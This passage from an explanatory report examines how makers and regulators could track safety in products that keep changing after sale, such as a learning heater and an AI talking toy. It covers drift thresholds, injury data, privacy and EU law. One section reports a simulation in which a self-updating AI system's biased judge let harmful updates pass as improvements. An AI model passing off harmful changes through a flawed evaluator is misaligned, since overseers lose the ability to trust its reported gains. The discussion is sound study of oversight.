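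One reliable reading can show that a heater has broken an output limit, but checking a failure-rate ceiling requires counting failures. The step limit and the total-change limit are useful when nobody knows what absolute rate to require, but they miss any faults already in the version the maker compares against. Neither limit would have caught the problem with Nest Protect's wave feature, which was there from the first day.

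### Small losses that add up

Suppose a toymaker releases any update that lowers a toy's refusal rate for dangerous questions by at most 0.5 percentage points from the previous version. Ten updates could each pass this test and together lower the rate from 95% to 90%.

The same thing can happen inside one home, where each day's learning is a small update. For example, when the heater's setting climbs from 21 °C towards the 28 °C its user keeps asking for, a step limit of 1 °C a day never triggers. A total-change limit of 2 °C triggers on day 4, and the 24 °C output limit triggers on day 6.

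If each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last, a series of successful trials can end with a drug much worse than the first. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied the same risk in medical software that its maker keeps updating, in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They simulated a diagnostic program and measured its sensitivity (the share of ill people it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears). An update was acceptable if it improved at least one measure and worsened the other by no more than five points.

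In one simulation, each proposed version lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the measure that lost points alternated. Each change looks reasonable on its own, but after two, both measures are 1.25 points lower. In another simulation, the proposed versions improved for a while, then alternately got worse and better. The table gives the sensitivity of the version in use at the end, averaged over 50 runs. Specificity was almost the same.

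| Approval policy | Slow decline | Ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

In the slow decline, comparing each update only with the last version let the program lose about seven points, more than the margin allowed for any one update. Comparing only with the first version worked well in that case but badly in the other, where the first version was mediocre. Once that program had improved, much worse updates could still pass.

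A fixed baseline is therefore not enough for a product that improves. In December 2024 the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, recommended testing each modified device against both the original and the last modified version. This solves most of the problem, but a product that rose from 70% to 80% could still slip back to 70% in small steps and pass both comparisons each time.

As a remedy, Feng and colleagues compared each proposed update with every version approved so far. To limit how often a bad update could pass by chance, they also set a budget for the chance of error across tests. Each test uses part of the budget, and the maker gets that part back once the test is old enough to drop out of a moving window. A second policy also returns some of the budget when a version proves better than the current benchmark.

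The strict policies were somewhat slower to accept improvements. When every proposal was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the run was about 75% under the first strict policy, compared with 77% when each proposal was checked only against the last version. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) reports a similar loss in a different setting. Strict checking of each update refused 17 valid updates and reached 74% of the statistical power of an ideal reference, or 82% with five times as many simulated datasets.

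A more serious limit is that the guarantees assume a constant population, with data that keep the same distribution. When Feng and colleagues let the ranking of versions change over time, the strict policy averaged 69% sensitivity over the run, below the 71% from never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) takes up this problem. Heaters have the same problem because their use changes with the seasons, so an update that looks harmless in July has hardly been tested.

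Sooner or later a maker will want to replace the baseline, perhaps because nobody can run the old version any more. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, requires a "bridge test" between the old baseline and the new one, with its own tolerance. The losses then have a ceiling:

total loss since the first baseline ≤ tolerance against the current baseline + sum of the tolerances at each replacement

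Suppose a toymaker replaces the baseline three times, each time allowing the new one to be up to 0.5 points worse than the last, and lets the toy fall one point below the current baseline. The toy can then be at most 2.5 points worse than the one that assessors accepted. This limit holds only if every comparison uses the same measure under the same conditions.

### What counts as a "sufficiently large change"?

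The UL 4600 note in the slides from CPSC's 2021 forum describes re-assessing the safety case after a "sufficiently large change to machine learning functionality". It doesn't give a number or unit for that change, or a starting point to measure it from.

Bio-creep suggests that engineers should measure change since the last re-assessment rather than since the last update. If they measure from the last update, a long series of small changes may never cross the threshold, even if they add up to a large one.

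Choosing the unit for the threshold is harder. It makes more sense to measure how much of the safety margin behind the safety case's claims a change has used up than to measure how far the model's parameters have moved. Moving all 24 of the heater's stored temperatures by 0.1 °C has little effect, while moving only the one for 3 a.m. by 6 °C could be dangerous. With the invented figures above, the heater starts at four overheated bedrooms per million heater-nights and has a ceiling of ten. Re-assessment could begin at seven, when half the margin is gone.

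Neither approach helps if the product stays the same while the home changes around it. At the same forum, Swathi Young of Integrity Management Services listed steps for validating AI products, the last of which was to renew certification after updates or after a period of time. A time limit would catch some problems that a limit on changes would miss. Feng and colleagues similarly suggested that experts might review the product thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic approval in between, because their statistical policies couldn't control errors indefinitely without holding back good updates.

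### How much risk is acceptable?

For consumer products, the EU has a worked-out scale of risk. National authorities use it when they report dangerous products through Safety Gate, the EU's rapid alert system. The current version is in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024), which has applied since 13 December 2024 and continues the approach of guidelines from 2019. An assessor works through four steps:

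1. Describe the shortest chain of events from the hazard to the injury, in three to five steps.
2. Grade the injury from 1 to 4.
3. Estimate the probability of each step over the product's foreseeable lifetime, and multiply.
4. Look up the result in the grid.

| Probability over the product's lifetime | 1: first aid is enough | 2: perhaps a hospital visit, recovery within six months | 3: hospital stay and lasting effects | 4: could be fatal or severely disabling |
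|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 2 | High | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 2 | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Low | High | Serious | Serious |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Low | Medium | High | Serious |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Below 1 in a million | Low | Low | Low | Low |

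Take a baby who overheats in a nursery, with invented probabilities. At some point in its life, one heater in 50 learns to keep a room at 27 °C or more all night. A baby sleeps in one such room in 20. One time in 20, nobody notices before the baby is dangerously hot, and one such baby in ten dies. The probability is

1/50 × 1/20 × 1/20 × 1/10 = 1/200,000

and the injury is grade 4, so the risk is medium. An update that made the unsafe learning ten times as common would raise it to 1 in 20,000, which is high. It would become serious only if more than 40% of all heaters learned to overheat a room.

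The result depends heavily on guesses about four probabilities. If each is really three times higher, their product is 81 times higher, about 1 in 2,500, and the risk is "serious". The grid also does not account for how many units are in use. With two million heaters in homes, a "medium" risk of 1 in 200,000 means that ten babies would be expected to die over the heaters' lifetime.

An authority might not need the grid here. The regulation presumes a serious risk when a product has probable harms of grade 3 or 4 and consumers can't reasonably be expected to protect themselves, or when the maker has not told them how. A sleeping baby fits that description fairly well, but the rule also requires the conditions for the risk to be inherent in the hazard.

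A "low" rating on this grid does not make a risk acceptable, because the European Union's product safety regulation still limits a safe product to the minimum risks compatible with its use. Under the same regulation, the availability of a safer product is not in itself a reason to call another one dangerous. On that wording, an update that makes a heater somewhat less safe than its earlier version doesn't seem to make it legally dangerous, so any limit on total change would have to come from the maker or a standard.

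Makers can also work backwards from an acceptable risk to a threshold. The last three steps of the nursery scenario have a combined probability of 1 in 4,000. To keep the whole chain below one in a million, fewer than one heater in 250 may ever learn to overheat a room at night. In a fleet of two million, the limit is 8,000 heaters, a number small enough to estimate and large enough to count.

### Why injuries come too late

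A maker could instead set the threshold on deaths directly, but a record without deaths proves little unless it is very long. If the true rate of fatal failures is p per use, the chance of seeing none in n independent uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a record of n uses without a fatal failure shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3/n (the "rule of three"). Showing a rate below one in a million therefore takes about three million uses without a fatal failure. If one occurs, it takes about 4.7 million uses in total.

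Two million heaters used nightly reach three million uses within two nights. But the Safety Gate probabilities are per product lifetime. To show from deaths alone that fewer than one heater in a million will kill somebody, the maker would need three million heaters to complete their lifetimes without a death, and it has sold only two million.

Updates make this worse because they restart the count. Suppose the maker sends a new version every month, and no heater in the fleet causes a death in the month after one release. That record is still compatible with up to three deaths a month. At that rate, there would be 360 deaths over ten years, or about one for every 5,600 heaters, which is well inside the "serious" band, the worst on the grid.

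The threshold usually has to be set on events that happen earlier and more often than actual harm, such as bedrooms above 24 °C, trips of the thermal cut-out or disagreements between two sensors. The chemical industry has gone further with this than consumer goods makers. *Process Safety Metrics*, a guide from the industry safety body CCPS, sets out shared definitions and threshold levels, both to let companies compare themselves with one another and to give early warning of trouble. A later edition gives near misses their own tier, after two tiers for actual events. Heater makers would likewise need a shared definition of an overheated bedroom before anyone could compare their rates.

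Warning signs have their own weakness because their link to injuries is an estimate, which was 1 in 4,000 in the nursery scenario. If parents trust the heater and stop checking the room, more babies could die while the count of overheated rooms stays the same. A maker can also lower the count without improving safety, for example by raising the temperature at which the cut-out trips. Injury reports are still worth collecting to check the estimate.

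### What false alarms and late alarms cost

A false alarm wastes engineers' time, and a late one lets harm continue. The choice between them is partly a matter of arithmetic. For 10,000 homes with pooled results, the CUSUM monitor described earlier could sound at either of two levels:

- At level 10, it detects a rise in failures from 1% to 3% after about 27 minutes, but false alarms may come every 13 hours.
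- At level 19.2, detection takes about 53 minutes, and a false alarm comes at most about once in 15 years.

If investigating an alarm costs €1,000 and four updates a year are faulty, the lower level could cost about €670,000 a year in false alarms. The higher level lets each fault run 26 minutes longer, which at 40,000 uses a day means about 14 extra failures per fault, or 58 a year. The higher level is therefore cheaper unless one extra failure costs more than about €11,500. A toy telling a rude joke costs less than that, but a failure with a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing somebody costs more, on any usual valuation of a life.

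The response matters too, because a needless recall costs far more than a needless look at the data. Let C be the cost of a response when nothing is wrong, and H the harm it prevents, net of its own cost, when something is. Acting is worthwhile when

chance that the alarm is real > C ÷ (C + H)

If pausing the learning costs €5,000 in support calls and would prevent €500,000 of harm, it is worthwhile once the chance that the product is unsafe reaches 1%. If a recall costs €500,000 and would prevent €600,000 of harm, the chance has to reach 45%.

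The maker can set two alarm levels on one monitor. With four real faults and about 670 false alarms a year, an alarm at level 10 is real less than 1% of the time. That justifies sending an engineer to look, but doesn't quite justify pausing the learning. An alarm at level 19.2 is real about 98% of the time, so the maker could let it stop the learning automatically.

This assumes that one party bears the losses from both kinds of mistake. In practice the maker pays for false alarms, while the household bears much of the loss from a late alarm. A maker that considers only its own costs will set the threshold too high.

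### People who can't protect themselves

The nursery scenario looked tolerable mainly because only one room in 20 had a baby in it. If the maker sells the same heater for nurseries, a baby will almost certainly be in the room, and the scenario's probability rises to 1 in 10,000, on the edge of "serious". EU law requires assessors to consider vulnerable consumers, such as children, older people and people with disabilities, and whether children are likely to use a product that wasn't intended for them.

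An average over the whole fleet can hide what happens to these groups. Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that self-driving cars must do more than beat human drivers overall. Among other things, they must not reduce total risk by shifting some of it onto other people. By the same reasoning, a heater update that kept ten adults from spending a night in hospital because of cold but overheated three babies would be hard to defend, even though seven fewer people would be harmed overall.

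An update can accidentally improve a product for some users while making it worse for others. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, 2024) examined AI models that look for collapsed lungs. Their performance fell by as much as 0.18 at new hospitals, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Retraining on data from the new hospitals raised performance there by up to 0.23, but made it significantly worse at the original hospital. Similarly, a talking toy retrained on ten-year-olds' conversations could get worse for the five-year-olds it was first assessed with.

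A separate ceiling for each vulnerable group takes much longer to check. If one heater in 20 is in a nursery, collecting three million clean nursery nights takes 20 times as long as collecting three million clean nights from all heaters. The maker also has to know which heaters are in nurseries. An output limit avoids both problems. The heater could limit bedrooms to 24 °C at night by default and allow more only after an adult confirms that no baby sleeps there.

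### Thresholds for speech

The Safety Gate scale can rate the harm from a toy's answer if the answer leads to a physical injury, such as a burn from a match. It is much less useful for a child who would rather talk to a toy bear than to other children, because it grades harm by medical treatment and months of lost functioning, and there is no agreed way to place loneliness on that scale.

A toy's maker can reasonably set the threshold at a single dangerous answer if the response is in proportion. In the earlier example of a fleet that gives a million answers a day, 100 of them harmful, this threshold would be crossed about every 14 minutes. After one confirmed answer that explains how to light a match, the maker could block that answer and add the question to the test suite. A rise in the rate of such answers would be a reason to go back to the previous model.

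For milder faults, including flattery, a limit on total change seems the most workable. The maker compares each new version's score on the fixed test suite with the accepted version's score, so nobody has to decide how much flattery is safe in absolute terms, although someone must still decide to accept the first version.

The limit should depend on the length of the conversation. Suppose a toy never fails in short conversations but fails in one out of ten long ones, and only 2% of conversations are long. Its overall failure rate is 0.2%, which may pass, but children who have long conversations with it face a risk 50 times higher in each one.

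A threshold on what a product says is only as reliable as the judge that scores its speech. Lonkar simulated a system that repeatedly proposed updates to itself, with a judge that overrated each new version's improvement by 0.25. Harmful updates made the system 0.10 worse but appeared to make it 0.15 better, which was above the 0.05 threshold for adoption. At least one harmful update got through in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated campaigns. None got through when Lonkar first measured the judge's error on a separate sample scored by a trusted method and allowed for it, though by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as about one campaign in 1,000. With this correction, the system accepted only 66% of good updates at 5,000 trials per update, and it needed 20,000 trials per update to accept them all. These results come from artificial data rather than a real product, but a toymaker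 that lets one chatbot grade another faces the same problem.

### What to do when a threshold is crossed

Makers have a range of responses, and each can do harm of its own.

| Response | When it fits | Harm it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the owner | The problem is in one home and an adult can fix it | Owners learn to ignore repeated warnings, and a sleeping baby can't read one |
| Stop the learning | The product is still within its limits but moving towards them | It freezes whatever the product has already learned |
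| Return to an earlier version or the baseline | A version exists that met every threshold | Old faults come back, and useful learning and evidence may disappear |
| Disable the feature | The product is still useful without it | People who depend on the feature lose it without notice |
| Recall the product | The fault is in the hardware, or the maker can't reach the units online | It is slow, and some owners never respond |

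A maker does not have to take these steps in order. If a heater has already learned to keep a nursery at 27 °C, stopping the learning would leave the room dangerously hot, so the maker should reset the temperature at once.

Switching everything off can be the most dangerous choice. In the earlier hypothetical example, a faulty update to two million heaters caused about twenty fires a year. If one household in 100,000 would come to serious harm from a winter night without heating, switching off all the heaters for one night would seriously harm twenty households, as many as the fires would in a year. It would be better to stop the model from controlling the heating schedule and leave the dial and the thermal cut-out working.

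Returning a product to its factory state also discards any improvements made since. In Feng and colleagues' second simulation, the first version detected 70% of ill people and the later approved versions about 80%, so a full reset would have lowered detection by about ten percentage points. It is usually better to return to the last version that met every threshold, though that version may contain a security hole that a later update closed.

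A rollback can't undo effects outside the product. Lonkar makes this point about AI agents that change records or send messages, and recommends working out in advance which actions can't be reversed and placing stricter controls on them. A child who has learned from a toy bear how to strike a match will still know how after the maker restores the bear's old model, so the maker would also have to tell the parents.

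Lonkar also asks for an explicit stop condition and explicit authority to stop. In a company, that authority means a named person who can halt an update without calling a meeting first. That person should also make sure the fix doesn't erase the evidence of what went wrong.

Recall is the last resort partly because of its legal definition. The EU defines it as getting the product back from the consumer, so switching a feature off remotely would not obviously count, although US regulators called it a recall when Nest did this in 2014. Under the Safety Gate rules, a voluntary recall also creates a presumption of serious risk. That gives makers a reason to prefer a quiet software fix, which may well be faster and safer for users but is much easier for outsiders to miss.

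Someone also has to decide when learning may start again. If the heater resumes learning as soon as its failure rate drops back below the ceiling, it may cross the ceiling again within days. A lower restart level helps. For example, learning could stop at ten overheated bedrooms per million heater-nights and resume at five. It also helps to keep learning off until engineers have found the cause of the failures.

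## What data does tracking need, and who holds them?

To find the cause of a failure, engineers need to know what state the product was in when it failed. According to CPSC staff, a panel at the agency's 2021 forum warned that this is hard when a product has changed since sale. A record made before the accident would mostly solve this problem.

### What an investigator would need

The formula used earlier, output = f(input, parameters, memory), gives most of the list.

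| What to record | Learning heater | Talking toy |
|---|---|---|
| Software and model version | Firmware number, which fixes the size of the learning step | Firmware number, filter version and exact version of the remote model |
| Learned parameters or settings | The 24 stored temperatures | Age setting and choice of model |
| Memory | Recent dial turns, if the software uses them | Notes about the child, and the conversation so far |
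| Inputs | Sensor readings and the time | What the child said |
| Actions | Heating on or off, trips of the cut-out | What the toy answered |
| User overrides | Turns of the dial, commands from a phone | Parents' changes and resets |

The records are small enough that storage is not the obstacle. If the heater logs its temperature, setting and heating state every five minutes, it makes 8,640 entries a month. At 16 bytes each, they take up about 140 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photo. An hour of conversation a day, kept as text, takes up less than two megabytes a month.

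An investigator could also try to recompute the heater's state by replaying the dial turns from the factory settings. A missing dial turn matters little, because every later correction for the same hour removes a quarter of the error. If the missing turn makes the calculated setting wrong by 1 °C, five more corrections reduce the error to about 0.24 °C. A missing version number is worse, because the investigator may not know which learning rule to apply. Two requests for 24 °C raise the setting from 20 °C to 21.75 °C under the original rule, but to 23 °C under the update that doubled the learning step.

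Replaying old questions doesn't work for the toy, because the same question can get a different answer each time and the supplier may have retired the model. The toy therefore has to save its answers.

Cars have carried event recorders for decades. US rules don't require carmakers to fit one, but any recorder they fit must save a standard set of measurements, including speed, accelerator and brake use in the five seconds before a crash. In December 2024 the road safety regulator extended that period to 20 seconds for future cars. These records of inputs and actions are of limited use if the software has changed since. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep to their lane without the driver steering, requires the software version to be identifiable for each event in the log.

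A household product also needs a different trigger from a car's recorder, which saves its data when the speed changes abruptly. The heater could save its data when its cut-out trips. But nothing happens to a toy bear when a child burns a hand a week after hearing from it how matches work, so the bear's log has to go back weeks. The fire that makes the heater's record important may also destroy it, so the heater would have to send copies out of the home regularly, and someone else would then hold them.

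### Who sees what

| Party | What it sees | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | The version it sent to each connected unit, and whatever the unit reports back | Injuries that nobody reports to it, and who was in the room |
| Supplier of a remote model | The text sent to the model, the answers and the exact model version | The child's age, unless the toymaker passes it on, and what happened afterwards |
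| Regulator | Injuries, and sometimes the brand | Versions, learned settings and memory |
| Owner | The product's behaviour, and the settings an app displays | The model version, and what happens in other homes |

Each party can check its own data carefully and still miss the hazard. Despite its monitoring, OpenAI suspended the maker of the Kumma bear only after PIRG published its tests. From text alone, it is hard to tell an adult tester pretending to be a child from a real child, or a toymaker's traffic from any other developer's.

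The data are also kept for different lengths of time. OpenAI has normally kept developers' traffic in its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. Hospital data can take longer than that to reach the regulator, so a supplier may have deleted the conversation before anyone connects it with an injury.

### The hospital sample

The CPSC's main source of injury data is the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS), which covers a sample of US hospital emergency departments. Until now, a coder at each hospital has read the emergency records, picked out the cases involving a consumer product, and entered them in a fixed set of fields.

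CPSC's *NEISS Coding Manual* (2020) lists those fields. They include the patient's age, up to two diagnoses, up to three product codes, the place and whether there was a fire. There is no field for a software version, model number or serial number. The product codes can distinguish a walk-behind lawn mower from a riding one, according to Courtney Griffin of the Consumer Federation of America, but they describe only types of product. A coder also writes a comment of up to 400 characters, which could mention a version if the emergency staff had written one down, but few patients arrive at a hospital with that information.

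Some of the harm most often linked to chatbots falls outside the system. The 2020 manual defines injury as damage to the body and excludes suicide attempts unless everyone involved is 12 or younger. A companion programme run for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collected self-inflicted injuries, about 38,000 cases a year according to CPSC's *Supporting Statement for Collection of Information*. Carrier Management (2025) reported in April that staff cuts at the CDC would end the collection of data on injuries unrelated to consumer products.

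NEISS also samples too few injuries to detect rare faults reliably. CPSC's *2024 Report to the President and Congress* puts the sample at almost 400,000 product-related cases a year, or roughly one in 30 of the injuries the agency estimates nationally. If a bad update injured ten people around the country, the chance that none of them appeared in the sample would be about (29/30)¹⁰, or 71%.

The useful detail comes from follow-up investigations, and there are few of them. The supporting statement, written in 2025, describes a year's work like this:

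| Source | Cases received | Selected for follow-up | Investigations completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEISS hospitals | 450,000 | 7,000 | 750 |
| News, complaints, death certificates and other sources | More than 525,000 | 4,000 | 2,950 |

Only one hospital case in 600 therefore leads to a completed investigation. Staff choose cases in categories that interest them, so a case involving a hazard the agency already suspects would be more likely to be investigated than one involving a new hazard.

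Investigators sometimes collect software information. Under CPSC's 2020 form for connected products, *Incident Investigation Assignment Instructions*, they record model numbers and the software versions on the product and on the phone that controls it. The form applies where the connection itself led to the incident or the hazard. It might not cover a heater that learned to overheat a nursery if the internet played no part, and it has no question about learned settings.

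The CPSC knows how to investigate a product whose danger depends on how people have used it. After a battery fire, its investigators use the form *BUNN04 High Energy Density Battery Fires* to ask how old the device was, how often its owner charged it, at what temperatures, and what happened in the 24 hours before the fire. A learning heater's danger also depends on past use, so the same questions would be a reasonable start. Investigators would ask how often the owner corrected the heater instead of how often they charged it.

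The other difficulty is that records can arrive after the product has changed. Half of the hospital records for 2023 reached the agency within 7 days of treatment, and 90% within 52 days. If a maker updates its product monthly, the slowest 10% of records concern versions it has already replaced at least once. Most death certificates arrive within two years, in which time the maker could have released 24 updates.

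### Reports from makers and the public

US companies must tell the CPSC within 24 hours of learning that a product may have a defect that could create a substantial hazard. This duty can start before anyone gets hurt, as it did with Nest Protect. For the full report that follows, CPSC's *Required Report Information* (2013) lists brand names, model numbers and date codes among the details that identify the product, and the regulation's text, as reproduced by LegalFix, also lists serial numbers. Software version is not among these identifiers. A maker reporting a faulty update would presumably name it, but a maker that hasn't realised the update is at fault has no prompt to report the software version.

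Consumers can also submit reports to the agency's public database. Its rules, reproduced by CustomsMobile, allow a brand, model, serial number, date of manufacture or "any other descriptive information", so owners can include the software version if they know it.

A serial number could largely replace a version number. If an investigator recorded it and the maker kept a history of the versions sent to each unit, the maker could look up which version the heater was running on the night of the accident. This would cost very little. The maker couldn't recover the heater's learned temperatures or a toy's memory this way unless it also had copies of them.

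In the EU, the General Product Safety Regulation requires a maker to notify the authorities without undue delay when it learns that its product has caused an accident involving death or serious harm to health. The regulation counts illnesses and chronic health effects, so it is broader than the NEISS definition of injury. The notice must give the product's type and identification number, and the circumstances of the accident if known, but it does not have to include a version number.

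Public databases of AI incidents are even weaker on this point. The OECD's monitor works from news reports, and the AI Incident Database, which accepts cases from anyone, depends heavily on them. They record a model version if a journalist found it out. PIRG's toy tests are a good source because the testers named the models behind Kumma, which parents who complain about a toy can rarely do.

### What privacy allows

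The most complete record of a talking toy's behavior is a transcript of a child's private conversations with it. Audio is worse for privacy because it also picks up siblings and visitors who never agreed to be recorded. In the US, online services need a parent's consent before collecting personal data from children under 13, and may keep the data only as long as reasonably necessary. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle government allegations that it had kept children's Alexa recordings indefinitely and undermined parents' requests to delete them.

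EU data protection law limits companies to the personal data they need for a stated purpose. Safety can be such a purpose, but a company would struggle to show that it needs to keep everything in case of an accident. The law also gives people a right to have their data erased, with an exception for data needed for legal claims.

The regulator has run into the same problem. It is replacing NEISS's hand coding with electronic health records, and sought identifiable records, through a contractor, for more than 10,000 types of injury or condition, according to KFF Health News' *Democrats Demand Trump Administration Halt Collection of Patients' ER Records*. Previously it had asked for patients' identities in fewer than 1% of cases. After hospitals and privacy advocates objected, the plan changed so that the contractor will filter the records and pass on only the minimum necessary, according to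 Route Fifty's *Trump administration softens demand for hospitals to share emergency room medical records* (2026). That protects patients, but someone still needs a way to contact the injured family and ask for the product's serial number.

A maker can learn a lot without collecting raw data. The heater can check its own temperatures and report only whether they went over the limit. With secure aggregation, which is often used with federated learning, devices scramble their answers so that the server can read only the total.

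A maker can also use differential privacy, the noise-adding method that SwiftKey's developers adopted. A number, ε, sets the strength of the protection. Adding or removing one home from the data may change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε is 1. For example, a maker might want to count how many of its 10,000 heaters have overheated a bedroom, when the true number is 100.

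| What the maker receives | Typical error added to the count of 100 | Can it tell which homes? |
|---|---|---|
| Each home's true answer | None | Yes |
| A securely aggregated total | None | No |
| A total with noise, once a year, ε = 1 | 1.4 homes | No |
| A total with noise, every week, with ε = 1 for the whole year | 74 homes | No |
| Answers that each heater randomises before sending, once, ε = 1 | 96 homes | No |

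The weekly reports do badly because each uses part of the year's privacy allowance and so needs 52 times as much noise. The last method does badly because every heater sends a false answer about 27% of the time, and the maker has to find 100 real cases among thousands of false ones.

The error matters much less in a large fleet. Among a million heaters with 10,000 overheated bedrooms, the weekly error is still 74, which is under 1% of the count. The error is proportionally larger for small groups, such as heaters in nurseries or toys that speak a minority language, and these may be the groups that most need monitoring.

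These statistics can't help after an accident, because they are designed to conceal individual homes. The maker in the second row knows that 100 bedrooms are too hot but not which ones, so it can't warn the families. The heater itself could warn them, at least if someone is awake.

For investigations, a sealed record seems the best compromise. Every day the product would encrypt a copy of its state with a key held by the household, and the maker would store the copy without being able to read it. After an accident, the family could unlock it. US law treats a car's crash data similarly, as the property of the owner or lessee, with exceptions such as court orders. Families may lose the key, or refuse to unlock the record because it shows that they ignored a warning, but this is still better than having only the burnt circuit board to examine.

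### Units that nobody can reach

All of this assumes that the product is online. Many aren't, and their absence biases the figures. Take the limit worked out earlier, under which no more than one heater in 250, or 0.4%, may ever learn to overheat a room. Suppose 70% of heaters report to the maker and 0.2% of those have overheated one. The fleet as a whole still breaks the limit if the rate among the silent 30% is above about 0.87%:

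0.7 × 0.2% + 0.3 × 0.87% ≈ 0.4%

A rate four times higher is quite possible, because an offline heater also misses the updates that fix faults. The maker could survey a sample of owners of offline units by post or telephone. Whenever it publishes a failure rate, it should also give the share of units that report.

Products are harder to track once their makers abandon them. A toy that depends on a remote model usually stops talking when the company stops paying for the service. Embodied, which made a talking robot for children called Moxie, announced in late 2024 that it was closing and that the robot would lose its main functions. Members of its technical team then worked on software that would let owners run the robot from their own computers. This is good for children who are attached to the robot, but each robot may then have a different model and settings, and no company compares it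 with a baseline.

A heater that learns by itself has no such natural end. It would keep adjusting its 24 temperatures for years after the last engineer had left and nobody was receiving its reports. It would be sensible for such a product, by default, to stop learning and return to its factory schedule if it hasn't reached its maker for some months. The maker would have to build this in before sale.

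### What the CPSC can do now

The CPSC, which would have to join these data together, has shrunk. Consumer Reports puts the agency's full-time staff at 546 in 2024 and an estimated 459 this year, according to Scripps News' *Consumer Reports sounds alarm over federal product safety watchdog*. The agency replied that it had issued more recalls and warnings than ever. Its budget request for fiscal 2026 was $135 million, about 10% below the year before, according to Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls And Recent Enforcement Actions*. Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Nominates Peter Feldman To Serve As CPSC Chairman And Commissioner* (2026) reports that two new commissioners have restored the agency's quorum, so it can vote on rules again.

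To find hazards sooner, the CPSC announced in 2025 that it would use AI to search social media, online reviews and import records. Morrison Foerster's *CPSC Modernizes with AI, Raising New Compliance Risks* warned that bots and misinformation could produce false positives. But reviews might be a decent source on products that change after sale, because owners write comments such as "it got worse after the update", which hospital coders would not record.

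The largest project is the new hospital system, NEISS-R. CPSC (2026) expects it to be fully effective by the beginning of 2027, with hospitals in all 50 states. The number of records should grow from about 400,000 a year to about 2 million, according to Foley & Lardner's *CPSC Announces Updated National Electronic Injury Surveillance System* (2026). If all the extra records were product injuries, the chance of missing all ten victims of that bad update would fall from 71% to about 16%. Some would probably concern other injuries, so the real gain is likely to be smaller. If staff still completed 750 hospital investigations a year, those would cover one record in about 2,700 instead of one in 600.

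NEISS-R would make injury counts faster and larger, but the agency's announcement does not mention software versions, and emergency staff will have no more reason to ask for them than before. The August 2026 AI strategy from CPSC staff proposes AI help for officers who evaluate product samples, but it also leaves out products that change after sale.

After a 2018 hearing on connected products, the agency's staff set out to develop a method for assessing how software and firmware updates affect safety, according to National Law Review. The 2026 strategy does not mention this work.

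In a modest version of tracking, makers could file a calendar of their updates with the agency, giving each version, its release date and the share of units that received it. Analysts could then check whether injuries or complaints rose after a release. This would need no new sensors or recordings from homes. Because the hospital codes don't identify makes, it would work only where a comment, a complaint or an investigator had named the product. It could detect an update that made heaters start fires, but not a single heater that had learned to overheat a nursery.

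## When does the law treat a changed product as a new one, and who answers for it?

Product safety law centres on the day a product goes on sale, so it works poorly for products that adapt afterwards. EU lawmakers have therefore written tests for a "substantial modification", a later change large enough for the product to be treated as new.

### The EU's general test

Because of the clause on learning in the European Union's General Product Safety Regulation, a heater's maker has to think about what the heater might learn as well as how it behaves out of the box. Under Article 13, a physical or digital change is substantial if it affects safety and meets three further conditions:

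1. The first risk assessment did not foresee it.
2. It changed the nature of the hazard, created a new hazard or increased the risk.
3. Consumers did not make it themselves, or have it made for them, for their own use.

Here is the test applied to three changes to the learning heater.

| Condition | Maker's update doubles the learning step | Heater learns to keep a bedroom at 27 °C | Owner bypasses the thermal cut-out |
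|---|---|---|---|
| Affects safety | Yes, the room can overheat sooner | Yes | Yes |
| Unforeseen | Depends on whether the maker assessed larger steps | Depends on which temperatures the maker assessed | Depends, since makers can foresee some tampering |
| More risk or a new hazard | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Not the consumer's own change | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Substantial? | Yes, if unforeseen | Unclear | No |

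A learned setting is hard to classify because the wording supports either reading. The owner turned the dial, so the result could count as the owner's own change. But the owner asked for one warm evening, not for a heater that warms the room every night.

A maker could avoid the label by writing a broad risk assessment. If the assessment covers every temperature the heater can reach, any temperature it learns to use was foreseen. But the maker would then have to show that the whole range is safe, which is probably what the lawmakers wanted.

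The second condition sets no minimum increase in risk. Read literally, it covers an unforeseen update that raises a risk from one in a billion to two in a billion. The Safety Gate grid could provide a scale, but Article 13 does not refer to it.

The label also has a limited effect. It transfers a manufacturer's obligations to someone else who modifies the product, such as a repair firm that installs its own software on heaters. The original maker already has those obligations, so the article doesn't require it to do a new assessment before it sends an update. The maker must keep its technical documentation up to date. If it has reason to believe the product is dangerous, it must immediately correct the fault, warn consumers and tell the authorities.

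That duty depends on the information the maker has. Makers must offer a channel for complaints, investigate the safety-related ones and keep a register of them, but the regulation does not require them to collect data from products in use. A maker that collects no data from its heaters may never have reason to believe that they overheat bedrooms.

The modification test does not apply to most adaptive products. Article 2 exempts products that have their own harmonised EU safety law from the block of manufacturers' obligations that includes this test. Mains heaters fall under the Low Voltage Directive, products with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth under the Radio Equipment Directive, and toys under toy law. The clause on learning still covers any risk that those laws leave out. For harmonised products, the Commission's non-binding handbook, the *Blue Guide*, uses a similar test and treats a software update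 as maintenance if it does not affect the product's compliance.

### Which products the AI Act treats as high-risk

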